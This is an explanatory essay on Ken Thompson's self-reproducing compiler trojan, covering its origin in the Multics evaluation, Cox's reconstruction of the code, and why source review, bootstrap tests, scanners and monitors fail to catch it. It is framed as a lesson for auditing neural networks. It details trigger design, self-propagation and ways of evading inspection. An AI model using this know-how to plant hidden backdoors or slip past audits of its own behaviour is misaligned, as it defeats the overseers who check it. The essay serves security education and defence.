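# Compiler backdoors that survive source inspection, and what they show about auditing neural networks

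## Source code, executables and compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program that translates the text programmers write into instructions a computer can run. People who check software for security mostly read the text and assume that the running program does what the text specifies. A backdoor in the compiler breaks that assumption by adding unwanted behaviour to other programs during translation, without changing their text. In the most persistent version, a compiler trojan, the hidden code also copies itself into every new compiler that the old one builds, so it survives even after its author deletes it from the compiler's own text. Two US Air Force officers described this possibility in 1974, and a 1983 lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system made it famous. Security researchers often call it the "trusting trust" attack, after the lecture's title.

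Neural networks, the learned systems behind current AI, raise a related worry. An automatic process produces a trained network, like a compiled program, from inputs that people can inspect. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, but no readable text specifies what those numbers ought to do. Whether any remedy for compilers also works for networks depends on the details of the compiler case.

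### From source code to executable

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation on detecting compiler trojans, gives this small example in the programming language C:

```
#include <stdio.h>
main() {
  printf("%d\n", 2+2);
}
```

The program calculates 2+2 and prints the answer. Someone who has never programmed can partly understand it, but a processor cannot run it. A C compiler reads these lines and writes a file of numeric instructions for one kind of machine. That file is the executable, and running it prints 4. Programmers also call it a "binary" or "object code", but Wheeler avoids "binary" because computers store all data, including source code, in binary form.

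Suppose two people compile the program with two different C compilers, both in good working order. Their executables will almost certainly differ, since each compiler has its own way of choosing and arranging instructions, and the two may even target different processors. Both executables must still print 4. One piece of source code therefore has many correct translations, which is awkward for anyone who wants to check a translation. A mismatch between the output of one compiler and the output of another proves nothing by itself. Nor can a checker always fall back on asking whether the two files behave alike, because, as Wheeler notes, that question is undecidable in general: no procedure answers it for every pair of executables. (Diverse double-compiling, the method in his title, gets around the difficulty by compiling twice.)

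The compiler is also an executable. Like the program that prints 4, it is a file of numeric instructions that somebody had to produce from source code.

### Why a new compiler needs an old one

Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. Such a compiler is called self-hosting, and the C compiler that came with Unix was one. This looks circular, because turning a C compiler's C source code into something a computer can run already requires a C compiler.

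In practice, developers compile each new version of the compiler with the previous one. They run the executable of version 1 on the source code of version 2 to get the executable of version 2, which will later translate the source code of version 3. The first compiler has no previous version, so its developers usually write it in another language that already has a compiler. The first compiler for the language Rust was written in the language OCaml, according to the rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does*, a page for people who work on the Rust compiler. Its developers abandoned that program long ago, and the only way to build a modern Rust compiler now is with a slightly older one. The build script downloads a recent executable and uses it to compile the new source code. Go, a language from Google, has a similar history. Version 1.4 of its compiler was written in C and compiles version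 1.5, which compiles version 1.6, and so on.

Once the old compiler has produced the new one, many projects run the new executable on its own source code and release the result. They do this so that the released compiler runs faster. A new version often contains better methods of producing fast instructions, but the old compiler translated it without those methods. The second compilation applies them to the new compiler's own code.

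Some notation makes the dependence plain. Wheeler writes $c(s, b)$ for the result of compiling source code $s$ with the compiler executable $b$. Let $v_1$ be the executable of the first version, and let $s_2$ and $s_3$ be the source code of the second and third. Then

$$v_2 = c(s_2, v_1), \qquad v_3 = c(s_3, v_2) = c(s_3, c(s_2, v_1)).$$

A reviewer who reads $s_3$ has examined only one of the two inputs that produced $v_3$. The other is the executable $v_2$, which was itself compiled by $v_1$. If every compiler in the line translates faithfully, reading $s_3$ is enough to know what $v_3$ does. But if one of them does not, $v_3$ may behave differently from what $s_3$ specifies, and nothing in $s_3$ would show it.

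### Correspondence and the two questions of an audit

A compiler translates source code faithfully if the executable it produces corresponds to that source code. In Wheeler's terms, correspondence means that the executable always behaves as the source code specifies, provided that the hardware and supporting software, such as the operating system, behave correctly. A faulty memory chip that makes the small program print 5 therefore does not make the translation unfaithful. But if the executable itself departs from the source code on even one input, it does not correspond to it, even if it follows the source code on a billion others.

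Wheeler calls an executable corrupted if it does not correspond to its putative source code, meaning the source code that someone claims it came from. Corruption can be accidental, as when a compiler bug mistranslates a line of the program. He calls an executable maliciously corrupted if someone corrupted it on purpose.

Malicious code of this kind has a trigger, which is the condition the attacker chose to set it off, and a payload, which is the code that then does the harm. Imagine a compiler that recognises the small program above and adds a few instructions to the executable that check the date and print 5 if it is 1 January 2030. The date is the trigger, and the instructions that print 5 are the payload. Before then the executable always prints 4, and the four lines of source code contain no date.

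Someone auditing a program can ask whether its source code is harmless and whether the executable corresponds to that source code, but confirming one does not settle the other.

An executable can match its source code and still be harmful, as the InterBase database server shows. Wheeler recounts that around 1994 a developer at the software company Borland gave the server a built-in account with full powers, under the name "politically" and the password "correct". Customers could not remove the account or change its password with normal commands, and Borland kept shipping it until 2001. The man who had launched InterBase, and who had left before the change, believed that the account only let one part of the database communicate with another. Whatever the motive, the backdoor was in the source code, so a faithful compiler would pass it on to every customer. Reading the source code was therefore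 the right way to look for it, and outside developers found the account less than six months after Borland published the code in July 2000.

People can review source code far more easily than executables, but they learn about the running program from that review only if the two correspond. Reading the source code of the imaginary program that prints 5 in 2030 would not reveal the problem, because the source code is harmless and the executable is corrupted. Whether the source code and executable correspond is therefore the more basic of the two questions in practice, even though the answer doesn't reveal intentions.

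### How the problem was first stated

The idea of a compiler that corrupts its own successors came from an attempt to break into Multics, a large operating system designed to let many users with conflicting interests share one computer. Karger and Schell made the attempt for the US Air Force in the early 1970s to show that Multics was not secure enough, and published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). Their retrospective, *Thirty Years Later* (2002), describes Multics as the most secure operating system available in the industry at the time of the attempt.

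Part of that work concerned what an intruder would do after getting in. Maintenance staff might at any time repair the flaw that had let him in, so he would want to leave a "trap door", now called a backdoor. He could put it in the source code, where it would survive every recompilation but a careful reader might notice it. Or he could alter a routine's executable directly. No listing of the source code would show that change, but recompiling the routine would replace the altered executable with a new one.

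Karger and Schell ran into this second difficulty. They had patched a trap door into the executable of one Multics routine at MIT, then learned that the developers were about to modify and recompile that routine for the next release, so they moved the trap door to another routine. It let any caller who supplied a particular 72-bit key read or change any word in the most protected layer of the system. When they briefed Honeywell, the manufacturer, in the spring of 1973, Honeywell removed the trap door simply by recompiling the routine.

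A trap door in the compiler would give the intruder the advantages of both hiding places. The innermost part of Multics was written mostly in PL/I. An intruder could alter the PL/I compiler so that it detected when it was compiling a module from that part of Multics and inserted a trap door into the executable. Recompiling the module would then put the trap door back. Karger and Schell observed that the trap door could also survive recompiling the compiler, because the PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I and the altered version would be used to compile the new one. They thought this attack was quite practical, though harder than their others because it required detailed knowledge of the compiler's design. They guessed it would cost perhaps five times as much as the work they had done, and they put the patch described above at 18 hours of labour and $80 of computer time.

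Karger and Schell proposed the compiler trap door but did not build one. The proposal was easy to miss. Multicians, a website on the history of Multics, describes the mention of it as "a few lines". But it undercut a precaution the Air Force was relying on. According to their 2002 retrospective, the contract for the Pentagon's Multics system required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the customer could recompile it. They add that the US government's later security criteria took account of the danger by requiring suppliers seeking the highest class to generate new versions from source code using a compiler kept under strict control.

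Ken Thompson turned the suggestion into a working program and made it the subject of his Turing Award lecture, which he gave in October 1983 and *Communications of the ACM* printed in August 1984. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), describes a C compiler altered so that the Unix login program would accept a password of Thompson's choosing, and altered again so that it would put both changes into any new C compiler it built.

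The program was much older than the lecture. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), which reproduces Thompson's code and runs it on a simulated machine, dates it to between June 1974 and June 1975, because the code does not work on the version of Unix released in June 1974 and the surviving files are dated June 1975. Thompson had therefore finished it within about a year of the Air Force report. He credited the report in the lecture but could not remember its title, and his reference list ends with an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

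Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ..." His demonstration supports this when reading the source code is the only check. He also made the much stronger claim that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves. Wheeler, however, argues in his dissertation that an independent second compiler can give good grounds for trusting a compiler somebody else wrote.

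Suppose an auditor reads every line of the source code of the login program and the C compiler, and correctly finds nothing wrong. To be safe, she rebuilds both from that source and replaces the installed copies. Without a second compiler, she has to use the old compiler's executable to rebuild them. If that executable contains the trojan, the new compiler will contain it too, and the new login program will still let a stranger log in.

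## How a compiler trojan reproduces itself

An old compiler can put a trojan into a new one only if it has a complete copy of the trojan, including the code that inserts it. Without that code, the trojan would disappear at the next rebuild. Thompson explained in three steps how to do this, beginning with a puzzle from his college days.

### A program that prints its own text

Thompson and his friends used to compete to write the shortest program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a quine. A print instruction followed by the program's full text in quotation marks cannot work, because the instruction and the quotation marks are themselves part of the text. They would also have to go inside the quotation marks, which would make the text longer, and so on without end.

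The way out is to store the text once and use it twice. This two-line example in the language Python comes from *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025), a blog post about the lecture:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`, with a gap, marked `%r`, where the template's own text belongs. The second line fills that gap with `s` and prints the result. Python puts quotation marks around whatever fills a `%r` gap and writes any line break in it as `\n`, so the first line prints exactly as the programmer typed it. In the rest of the template, `\n` becomes a real line break and `%%` becomes a single `%`, which produces the second line. The template doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, because the program uses `s` both as the template and as the text that fills the gap.

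Thompson's own example, in C, stores the text as a list of more than 200 character codes, which it prints first as numbers and then as characters. He pointed out that another program can easily write a self-printing program like this, and that the self-printing program can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it will reproduce along with everything else. If a programmer adds the same instruction to the end of the Python program and to the template, the program does something extra and still prints itself exactly. In a compiler trojan, the baggage is the code that attacks the login program.

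### A fact that survives only in the executable

Thompson's second step involves no malice at all. C programmers write `\n` inside a piece of text to mean "start a new line here". The compiler has to replace those two characters with the number that stands for a new line, which is 10. In simplified form, the part of the compiler's own source code that does this looks like this:

```
c = next();
if (c == '\\') {
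    c = next();
    if (c == 'n')
        c = '\n';
}
```

If the next character is a backslash and the one after it is an `n`, the result is `\n`. These lines define `\n` in terms of itself, without the number 10 appearing anywhere. This works because the compiler that translates them already replaces `\n` with 10, and so puts a 10 into the new compiler's executable.

A compiler that had no rule for `\n` would have rejected these lines, so the developer first has to write `c = 10`, compile that, and install the result as the official compiler. The developer can then change the line to `c = '\n'`, and from then on each compiler executable passes the number to the next without the number appearing in the source code. Thompson's example was the vertical tab, `\v`, which has the number 11. He said that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen, because the programmer states the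 fact once and can then remove it.

A mistake would pass from each compiler to the next in the same way. Suppose the developer had typed 12 instead of 10 and then changed the line to `c = '\n'` without noticing the error. Every later compiler in the chain would translate `\n` as 12, and the source code would look correct.

This number differs from a trojan in that the clean source code contains `\n` where the 10 has to go, but contains nothing that stands for a trojan. The old compiler therefore has to detect that it is compiling a compiler and add the trojan without any instruction in the source, which is why the attack needs a self-reproducing program.

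### The two triggers

Thompson's first trigger was a pattern in the login program's source code, and its payload made that program accept his chosen password as well as the user's real one. By itself, this backdoor would have had the same weakness as the trap doors in Multics. A reader could find it in the compiler's source code, and if Thompson deleted it there, the next rebuild would remove it from the executable.

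He therefore added a second trigger, a pattern in the source code of the compiler. Its payload is a self-reproducing program that inserts both triggers and both payloads. According to Wheeler, an attack of this kind needs at least two triggers to be useful, one to do something the attacker wants and another to carry the attack into future compilers.

The table shows how the trojan passes from one build to the next. As before, $c(s, b)$ is the result of compiling source code $s$ with compiler $b$. In the table, $s$ is the compiler's clean source code, $t$ is the same code with the trojan added, and $g$ is the clean compiler the attacker starts with.

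| Source code | Compiler used | Executable produced | Where the trojan is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler with trojan, $t$ | Clean compiler, $g$ | $A = c(t, g)$ | In the source code and in $A$ |
| Clean compiler, $s$ | $A$ | $B = c(s, A)$ | Only in the executables $A$ and $B$ |
| Clean compiler, $s$ | $B$ | $C = c(s, B)$ | Only in the executables $A$, $B$ and $C$ |
| Clean login program | $C$ | Login program with an extra password | Still in $C$; the login program has the backdoor but cannot spread it |

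The attacker needs the altered source code $t$ only for the first row and can then destroy it. Everyone who rebuilds the compiler afterwards, including a careful auditor working from $s$, copies the trojan for the attacker.

### Thompson's original code

The lecture gave only an outline of the trojan. After a talk in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, emailed him that September and received a 99-line C file and a 20-line script. Cox published them in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. Nobody had noticed that the same files were also on old tapes that a Unix archive had put online two months earlier.

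Thompson's trojan works by editing text, which surprised Cox, who had expected it to need complicated pattern matching deep inside the compiler. The C compiler of the time first ran the source code through a preprocessor, which reads the program line by line and prepares it for the later stages. Thompson's code sits in the preprocessor and changes certain lines just after the preprocessor reads them. The later stages then translate the changed text, while the file on disk stays the same.

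The trojan recognizes the login program by a single line, `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which encrypts the password a user has typed. It skips any tabs at the start of each line it reads and compares the next 21 characters with that text. If they match, it appends code to the line to check whether the user typed `codenih`. If so, the added code changes two variables so that the login program's own comparison, which comes next, accepts the password.

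To find the compiler, the trojan looks for three lines in order. The first, `av[4] = "-P";`, is unusual enough to identify `cc.c`, the compiler's source file. The second, `while(getline()) {`, begins the loop that reads each line of a program. Other programs might well contain that line, so the trojan ignores it unless it has already seen the first one. Inside the loop, it adds a call to `codenih`, its own line-checking function. It then looks for the third line, `fflush(obuf);`, near the end of the preprocessor's work, and adds a call to `repronih`, which does the copying.

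If the trojan has found all three lines by the end of the file, `repronih` writes out the trojan's complete source code as if it were the last part of `cc.c`. It works like the Python example. A list of numbers holds the text of the trojan, with a percent sign marking the gap where the list itself belongs. The function writes the text before the gap, then the whole list as numbers, and then the text after the gap. The percent sign could not appear anywhere else in the trojan, so Thompson used its character code where the function checks for it. The 20-line script creates the list the first time, which expands the trojan's source code from 1,163 bytes to 7,576, and the compiler produces the list from then on.

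Thompson also made the trojan do nothing when the C compiler was run with an option that printed the preprocessor's output instead of compiling it. Otherwise, anyone who used that option on the login program would have seen the added instructions.

### Running it again

Cox ran the code on a simulated machine with the Sixth Edition of Unix, which Bell Labs released in 1975. He altered a copy of `cc.c` by hand and compiled both versions with the clean compiler. The clean source produced an executable of 10,724 bytes, and the altered source produced one of 12,918 bytes. He then compiled the clean source with each of the two resulting compilers. The clean compiler again produced an executable of 10,724 bytes, but the altered compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes.

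That second altered compiler ($B$ in the table) differed from the first ($A$) in six bytes, because the compiler stores the source file's name in the executable and Cox had called his altered file `ccevil.c`. One more round produced a compiler ($C$) that was bit-for-bit identical to $B$, and any further rebuild from the same source code would give the same file again.

Cox then installed the altered compiler and rebuilt the compiler and the login program from their clean source code. The new compiler was still 12,918 bytes long. He logged out and back in as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine, by typing `codenih` as the password.

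Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler to show that the method does not depend on 1970s programming practices. This version changes source code as the compiler reads it, so a program written to print "hello, world" prints "backdoored!" instead. A second change copies the first into any new Go compiler. After he removed his changes from the source code and reinstalled the compiler, the version-control software showed no differences from the official source code, but the test program still printed "backdoored!".

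### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tested the trojan on his own machine, and in the mid-1970s it also got into the compiler used by another Bell Labs group, the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), which built a version of Unix for software developers. The people involved agree that this happened, but they give different accounts of how the group noticed the trojan, how the incident ended, and whether anyone in the group understood it.

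Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, described the episode a year before the lecture in *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982), a post to an online discussion group. He wrote that they had installed the altered preprocessor on one other system at the Labs, where it lasted several months until someone happened to copy a clean preprocessor from a different machine. He did not mention anyone finding it. He promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the trojan, but admitted to "considerable temptation", because the US National Security Agency was then acquiring the system.

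In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), Mashey, who was in the PWB group, says the group discovered the trojan. They were taking executables from Thompson's machine as well as source code because Ritchie kept adding features to C and then rewriting the compiler to use them, so a group's old compiler often could not compile the new one. Mashey thinks it was his officemate who noticed a function name in the executable that he could not find in the source code. Mashey then logged in to Thompson's machine and found the trojan's code there. He also remembers hearing Thompson and the cryptographer Robert Morris joke about trying it on the National Security Agency.

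Thompson remembers a different clue. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, an email to a mailing list on the history of Unix, Thompson (2021) wrote that PWB recompiled the compiler and found that it had grown by one byte, then did it again and found that it had grown by another. He said the extra byte came from a bug of his own. The group experimented with the compiler until they broke the self-reproducing part, and he was not sure whether they ever realised what was going on. At the talk in 2023, he said more definitely that they had broken the trojan without finding out what it was.

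Cox compared many tellings of the story and concluded that PWB noticed the compiler growing, eventually stopped the trojan from reproducing, and ended up with a clean compiler. The growth came from a bug, which Thompson told Cox added a zero byte to a piece of stored text in each generation. Cox identified the stored text as the list that holds the trojan's own text. Executables on that version of Unix always had an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes on every second rebuild. The surviving code does not have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the version that did.

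Wheeler, in contrast, writes that the attack on the other Bell Labs group "was never detected". That fits Thompson's belief that nobody understood the trojan, but it is hard to defend now because both Thompson and Mashey say that the group noticed something wrong with the executable. Their disagreement about whether the group understood it is harder to resolve. Mashey was in the group and says that he found the code himself, though he was speaking more than forty years later. Thompson was watching from outside and admitted in his email that he was unsure. Their two clues are compatible, since someone puzzled by a growing compiler might well look through the names in its executable. Ritchie's ending is harder to fit in, unless the group finally got rid of the trojan by using the clean copy from another machine.

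Wheeler also writes that Thompson subverted the disassembler, a program that turns an executable back into readable instructions, so that it would hide the trojan. Elsewhere in the dissertation he names the symbolic debugger instead, a tool for examining programs as they run. The lecture mentions neither, and the published code alters only the login program and the compiler. Wheeler thanks Thompson for comments on his work, so he may have heard this from Thompson, and the version that PWB received certainly differed from the one that survives. But without other evidence, the claim that Thompson also corrupted an inspection tool is best treated as unconfirmed.

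Accounts agree much more closely that the trojan never left Bell Labs, though the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats a rumour that the altered login program reached the research company BBN and let somebody log in there as "kt". Thompson told Cox that this could not have happened. Cox adds that the login backdoor only accepts an extra password for existing accounts, so it could not have created a "kt" account.

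In none of these accounts did anyone find the trojan by reading the compiler's source code. The clues were a bug and function names in the executable, and a more careful attacker could have removed both.

### Fragility

A trojan that looks for exact text depends on programmers not changing that text. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility. Thompson's code was open to all three kinds of failure that Wheeler includes in the term: the trigger could fire when the attacker did not intend it to, it could fail to fire when he did, or the payload could stop working.

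Suppose a developer renames the variable `pwbuf` to `password` in the login program. The rename doesn't change what the source code does, but the code no longer matches the trigger's 21 characters, so the compiler will build the next login program without the backdoor. The attacker loses access without anyone discovering the backdoor. If the developer instead renames `np`, one of the two variables that the payload adjusts, the trigger still fires, and the compiler reports an error about `np`, which no longer appears in the file.

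Changes to the compiler's source code can stop the trojan from reproducing. If someone rewrites the line `av[4] = "-P";`, the trojan fails to recognize the source code as the compiler's, and the new compiler does not contain the trojan. Rewriting only `fflush(obuf);` would be worse for the attacker. The trojan adds a call to `codenih` before it looks for that line, but supplies the function only after finding it. The build would therefore fail with an error about a missing function, `codenih`, whose name appears nowhere in the source code.

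Thompson's code fails on the June 1974 version of Unix because the preprocessor in that version only processed files that began with the character `#`, and `cc.c` did not. As Cox points out, a trojan in the preprocessor would therefore never have altered the compiler's own source code. A character omitted for unrelated reasons thus prevented the trojan from reproducing.

A defender would be wrong to rely on this. An attacker can include many narrow triggers aimed at different parts of the compiler, so that the others still work when one fails. He can also attack several targets, such as the login program and the networking software, and keep a way into the system after losing one of them. Wheeler notes that the attacker could then install new triggers to replace those that have stopped working. The attacker need not put them in the compiler. Thompson said he could have chosen any program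 that handles other programs, such as an assembler, which turns low-level instructions into machine code, or a loader, which prepares an executable to run.

Each addition carries some risk for the attacker because it might misfire. But a misfiring trojan may look like an ordinary compiler bug. Programmers are used to those, and Wheeler warns that they may rewrite their own code to avoid the problem and leave the compiler as it is.

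## Why testing and inspection miss the trojan

An auditor who suspects a compiler would normally start with checks that work well on other software, such as reading the source code, rebuilding the program and running tests, and perhaps scanning the executable or monitoring it as it runs. Some of these checks would catch a careless compiler trojan, but a careful one can pass all of them as auditors usually carry them out. Auditors have more room to improve some of these checks than others.

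### Reading the source code

Reading source code can catch attacks made in the source code itself. In 2003 somebody tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel that used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In C, `=` changes a value and `==` only compares two values, so the addition looked like a harmless check. According to Wheeler, the tools that record changes to the kernel's source code immediately flagged a discrepancy, and developers who looked at the change quickly recognised an attack.

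Reviewers can't find a compiler trojan in the source code because the attacker has deleted it from there. McDermott's *A Technique for Removing an Important Class of Trojan Horses* describes Thompson's trojan as undetectable by any search of the compiler's source code.

Even a mathematical proof that the compiler's source code translates every program correctly does not rule out a trojan. The proof covers the executable only if the executable corresponds to the source code, which the auditor doesn't know. *Compiler Verification Revisited* (Goerigk, 2000) demonstrates this with a corrupted compiler that also passes the check developers commonly run when they rebuild a compiler.

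### Rebuilding the compiler

That check is the compiler bootstrap test, which Goerigk credits to Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the language Pascal. Developers start with an existing compiler, $\bar m$, and the source code $s$ of the compiler they want to test. They compile $s$ three times, using the result of each compilation for the next:

$$m_0 = c(s, \bar m), \qquad m_1 = c(s, m_0), \qquad m_2 = c(s, m_1).$$

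Then they check whether $m_1 = m_2$, bit for bit.

The first two results, $m_0$ and $m_1$, usually differ because different compilers translated them. But they come from the same source code, so if both translations are faithful, they behave the same way and should produce identical files, $m_1$ and $m_2$ respectively, when they compile $s$. By Goerigk's theorem, as Wheeler restates it, $m_1$ and $m_2$ must match if $\bar m$, $m_0$ and $s$ are correct, the new compiler is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), every compilation finishes and the hardware works.

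A mismatch therefore proves that at least one of these conditions is false, and developers find many accidental bugs this way. But the test can also pass when a condition is false. For example, a compiler that mistranslates the division of decimal fractions will pass if its own source code never divides any, because the test only exercises the features that the compiler uses.

A trojan can also pass the test by copying itself. If $\bar m$ contains one that does this reliably, then $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ contain it too, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ match. This happened when Russ Cox ran Thompson's surviving code.

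A fixed point is a value that a process leaves unchanged. Here, it is a compiler $m$ for which $c(s, m) = m$, and the bootstrap test checks whether the rebuilding has reached one. The same source code can have more than one fixed point, as Worley (1993) pointed out in a newsgroup post, *Re: Compiler bootstrapping*. The clean compiler and the altered one are both fixed points, and the starting compiler determines which one the rebuilding reaches. Programmers working on GCC, a widely used C compiler, argued about this in April 2004. One said that GCC's three-stage build should give the same bits whatever compiler started it. Another, Tom Lord, replied in *Re: Of Bounties and Mercenaries* (2004) that the "fixed point" part was easy and the "secure" part was not. Lord was right, because the first programmer's claim holds only if the starting compiler translates faithfully.

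The test is still worth running because attackers make mistakes. The version of Thompson's trojan that reached the Programmer's Workbench group kept growing as the group rebuilt it, so it would eventually have failed.

Goerigk's corrupted compiler makes no such mistake. *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006), a student thesis, reconstructs it. Like Thompson's, it has one trigger for the login program and one for the compiler, but when it is given the compiler's clean source code, it outputs a copy of itself. It therefore always passes the bootstrap test, because $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are all copies of $\bar m$. Goerigk had proved the clean source code correct with ACL2, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2* (Goerigk, 2000), a set of slides for a workshop talk, reports that ACL2 had also checked the negative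 result, that verifying the source code and passing the bootstrap test, even together, cannot rule out a corrupted compiler. Proving this takes only one counterexample, a correct $s$ and a corrupted $m$ with $c(s, m) = m$, and doesn't make corrupted compilers any more likely.

### Running test programs

Goerigk and Langmaack's *Will Informatics be able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based Systems?* (2001) observes that an attacker can make the compiler mistranslate exactly two programs, itself and one target. A tester would have to happen to choose one of these two from billions of possible test programs.

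This overstates the difficulty in one respect, because everyone who builds Unix from source code compiles the login program. But a tester who does so sees nothing wrong. The new login program accepts the right passwords and rejects the wrong ones until somebody types the attacker's password.

Thompson's password, `codenih`, had seven characters. With 128 symbols to choose from, as in the standard ASCII character set, the number of possible seven-character passwords is

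$$128^7 = (2^7)^7 = 2^{49} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{14}.$$

Suppose a tester tries a billion of them at random. The chance that one is correct is about

$$\frac{10^9}{2^{49}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-6},$$

or roughly 2 in a million. At a million guesses a second, those billion guesses would take about 17 minutes, but working through half of all the possibilities would take about nine years. A longer password puts the search completely out of reach. Karger and Schell's trap door in Multics needed a 72-bit key, and a billion random guesses would find that with a chance of about 2 in ten trillion.

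Accidental faults are much easier to find. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of all inputs, then $n$ random tests reveal it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small. A million tests have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a fault that affects one input in a million. John Regehr, a computer scientist who tests compilers, has run experiments on about this scale. Regehr reports on his blog that a million randomly generated programs exposed a single case in which GCC produced wrong code, and that its developers quickly fixed the bug. A second million exposed none. GCC's optimiser, the part that makes programs run faster, was off in these runs, and he expected a few mistranslations per million with it on.

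Nobody chose where those bugs would appear, so a large enough random sample will probably include some of the inputs they affect. An attacker can choose a trigger that random tests will almost never include. A program generator is very unlikely to write `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` by chance, and even if it did, the tester would still need the password to see any difference. Goerigk and Langmaack distinguish safety work, which can rely on bugs being statistically distributed, from security work, which has to allow for somebody's intent. A billion passed tests are strong evidence against a fault that affects one input in a million, but almost no evidence against a backdoor that responds to one input in $2^{49}$.

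### Scanning for known patterns

The password calculation assumes that the tester does not look inside the login program. If the compiler has stored `codenih` there as ordinary text, a search of the executable would find it. In a survey of scanning tools as of 2009, Wheeler describes rules that look for stored text resembling a password or cryptographic key, network connections in programs that should not need them, and date checks that might set off a time bomb.

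These scanning rules could well catch a careless attacker, but a careful one can run the same scanner on his own code and keep revising the code until the scanner stops flagging it. For example, storing the password in scrambled form is enough to hide it from a search for readable text.

Antivirus programs mostly look for patterns of instructions from malicious programs that somebody has already found. This can work even for attacks on compilers. In 2009 researchers discovered a virus called Win32.Induc, which altered installed copies of the compiler for the language Delphi so that they infected every program they built. Once researchers have a sample, a scanner can search for it. But scanners have no pattern for a trojan that was written for one compiler and has never been found. Wheeler also discusses scanners that can detect malicious code despite common disguises, but these too need a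 known pattern.

Other tools, of which Tripwire is the best known, record the state of important files and raise an alarm when one changes. They would detect a compiler that someone replaced on a running system, but not one that was already corrupted when they first recorded it. After a rebuild, the owner expects the compiler's executable to change, so an alarm would not seem suspicious.

### Reading the executable

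The trojan is in the executable but not in the source code, so an auditor who read and understood the whole executable would find it. Thompson's altered compiler was under 13,000 bytes long, and a patient expert might have managed this. Wheeler considers it impractical for modern compilers because they are large, complex and change often. Modern compilers also rearrange programs heavily to make them faster, so the instructions in an executable do not follow the source code line by line. A tool that automatically compared the two would have to understand these rearrangements, and Wheeler expects it to be about as complex as a compiler.

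The auditor also needs a program to show her the executable, usually a disassembler or a debugger. If the suspect compiler built that program, the attacker could have added a third trigger to the compiler that recognises the program's source code, and a payload that makes the program omit the trojan's instructions from what it shows her.

*Countering "Trusting Trust"* (Schneier, 2006) and the conference paper *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) both repeat the unconfirmed story that Thompson did this. The attack would work in principle, whether or not he tried it. The auditor's best defense is to copy the file to an unrelated machine and examine it with tools that the suspect compiler never touched. That makes it much harder for an attacker to control what she sees, but she still has to read the whole executable.

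### What no program can decide

No program can always tell an auditor correctly whether an executable contains a backdoor. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not properties of their text, such as length. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

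No checker can determine, for every login program, whether it would ever accept `codenih` as a master password. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program $P$ finishes. We would write a login program that first runs $P$ and then, if $P$ finishes, accepts `codenih`. This login program has the backdoor exactly when $P$ finishes, so checking it for the backdoor would settle whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

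There is also no procedure that can decide in every case whether two executables behave alike. Wheeler gives an argument from Fred Cohen's early work on computer viruses. If a procedure $D$ could always decide this correctly, we could write two programs, $E_1$ and $E_2$, that each begin by running $D$ on the pair of them. (Each can get the text of both programs by the same trick that lets a program print itself.) If $D$ reports that they behave alike, $E_1$ prints 4 and $E_2$ prints 5. If $D$ reports that they differ, both print 4. $D$ is wrong in either case, so no such procedure exists.

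An auditor may still be able to check a particular executable, even though both results rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. For example, anybody who knows the processor's instructions can confirm that a short executable prints 4. An automatic checker can also be useful if it gives correct answers for some programs and reports the rest as undecided.

In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, Regehr suggests compiling each function of a program twice and using a comparison tool to prove the two versions equivalent. He called the tool hypothetical but plausible. Working function by function replaces one enormous comparison with many small ones. Goerigk and Langmaack's group had people check a compiler's translation by hand, and kept each step small by translating through a series of closely related languages. Wheeler thinks such inspection would take a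 great deal of labour on industrial compilers, and the labour is a bigger obstacle for an auditor than undecidability.

Rice's theorem also limits the attacker, who cannot write a trigger that recognises all programs that behave like a C compiler and no others. Thompson's trojan had to look for particular lines of text, so small changes to the source code could disable it.

### Watching it run

Monitoring the compiler and the programs it builds for suspicious activity would also miss the trojan, because their activity looks normal. Security software can catch a word processor that starts deleting files, because word processors do not normally do that. But a corrupted compiler reads source code and writes executables, as every compiler does, and a corrupted login program decides who may log in. When the attacker uses his password, it looks like any other successful login.

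A monitor could do better only if it knew what the source code required at each step and compared that with what the program did. Wheeler objects that such a monitor would have to run all the time, slowing the machine down, and that it would be far more complex than a compiler. Somebody would also have to compile the monitor, and the suspect compiler could corrupt it like any other program. Even if the monitor worked, it might raise the alarm only after the attacker had got in.

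### The missing clean copy

The altered compiler is easy to tell from a clean one when both are available. In Cox's experiment, their executables differed in length by more than 2,000 bytes. But the auditor has only one of them. The bootstrap test compares her compiler with the one it produces from its own source code, and Tripwire compares it with an earlier copy, so neither provides a clean compiler for comparison.

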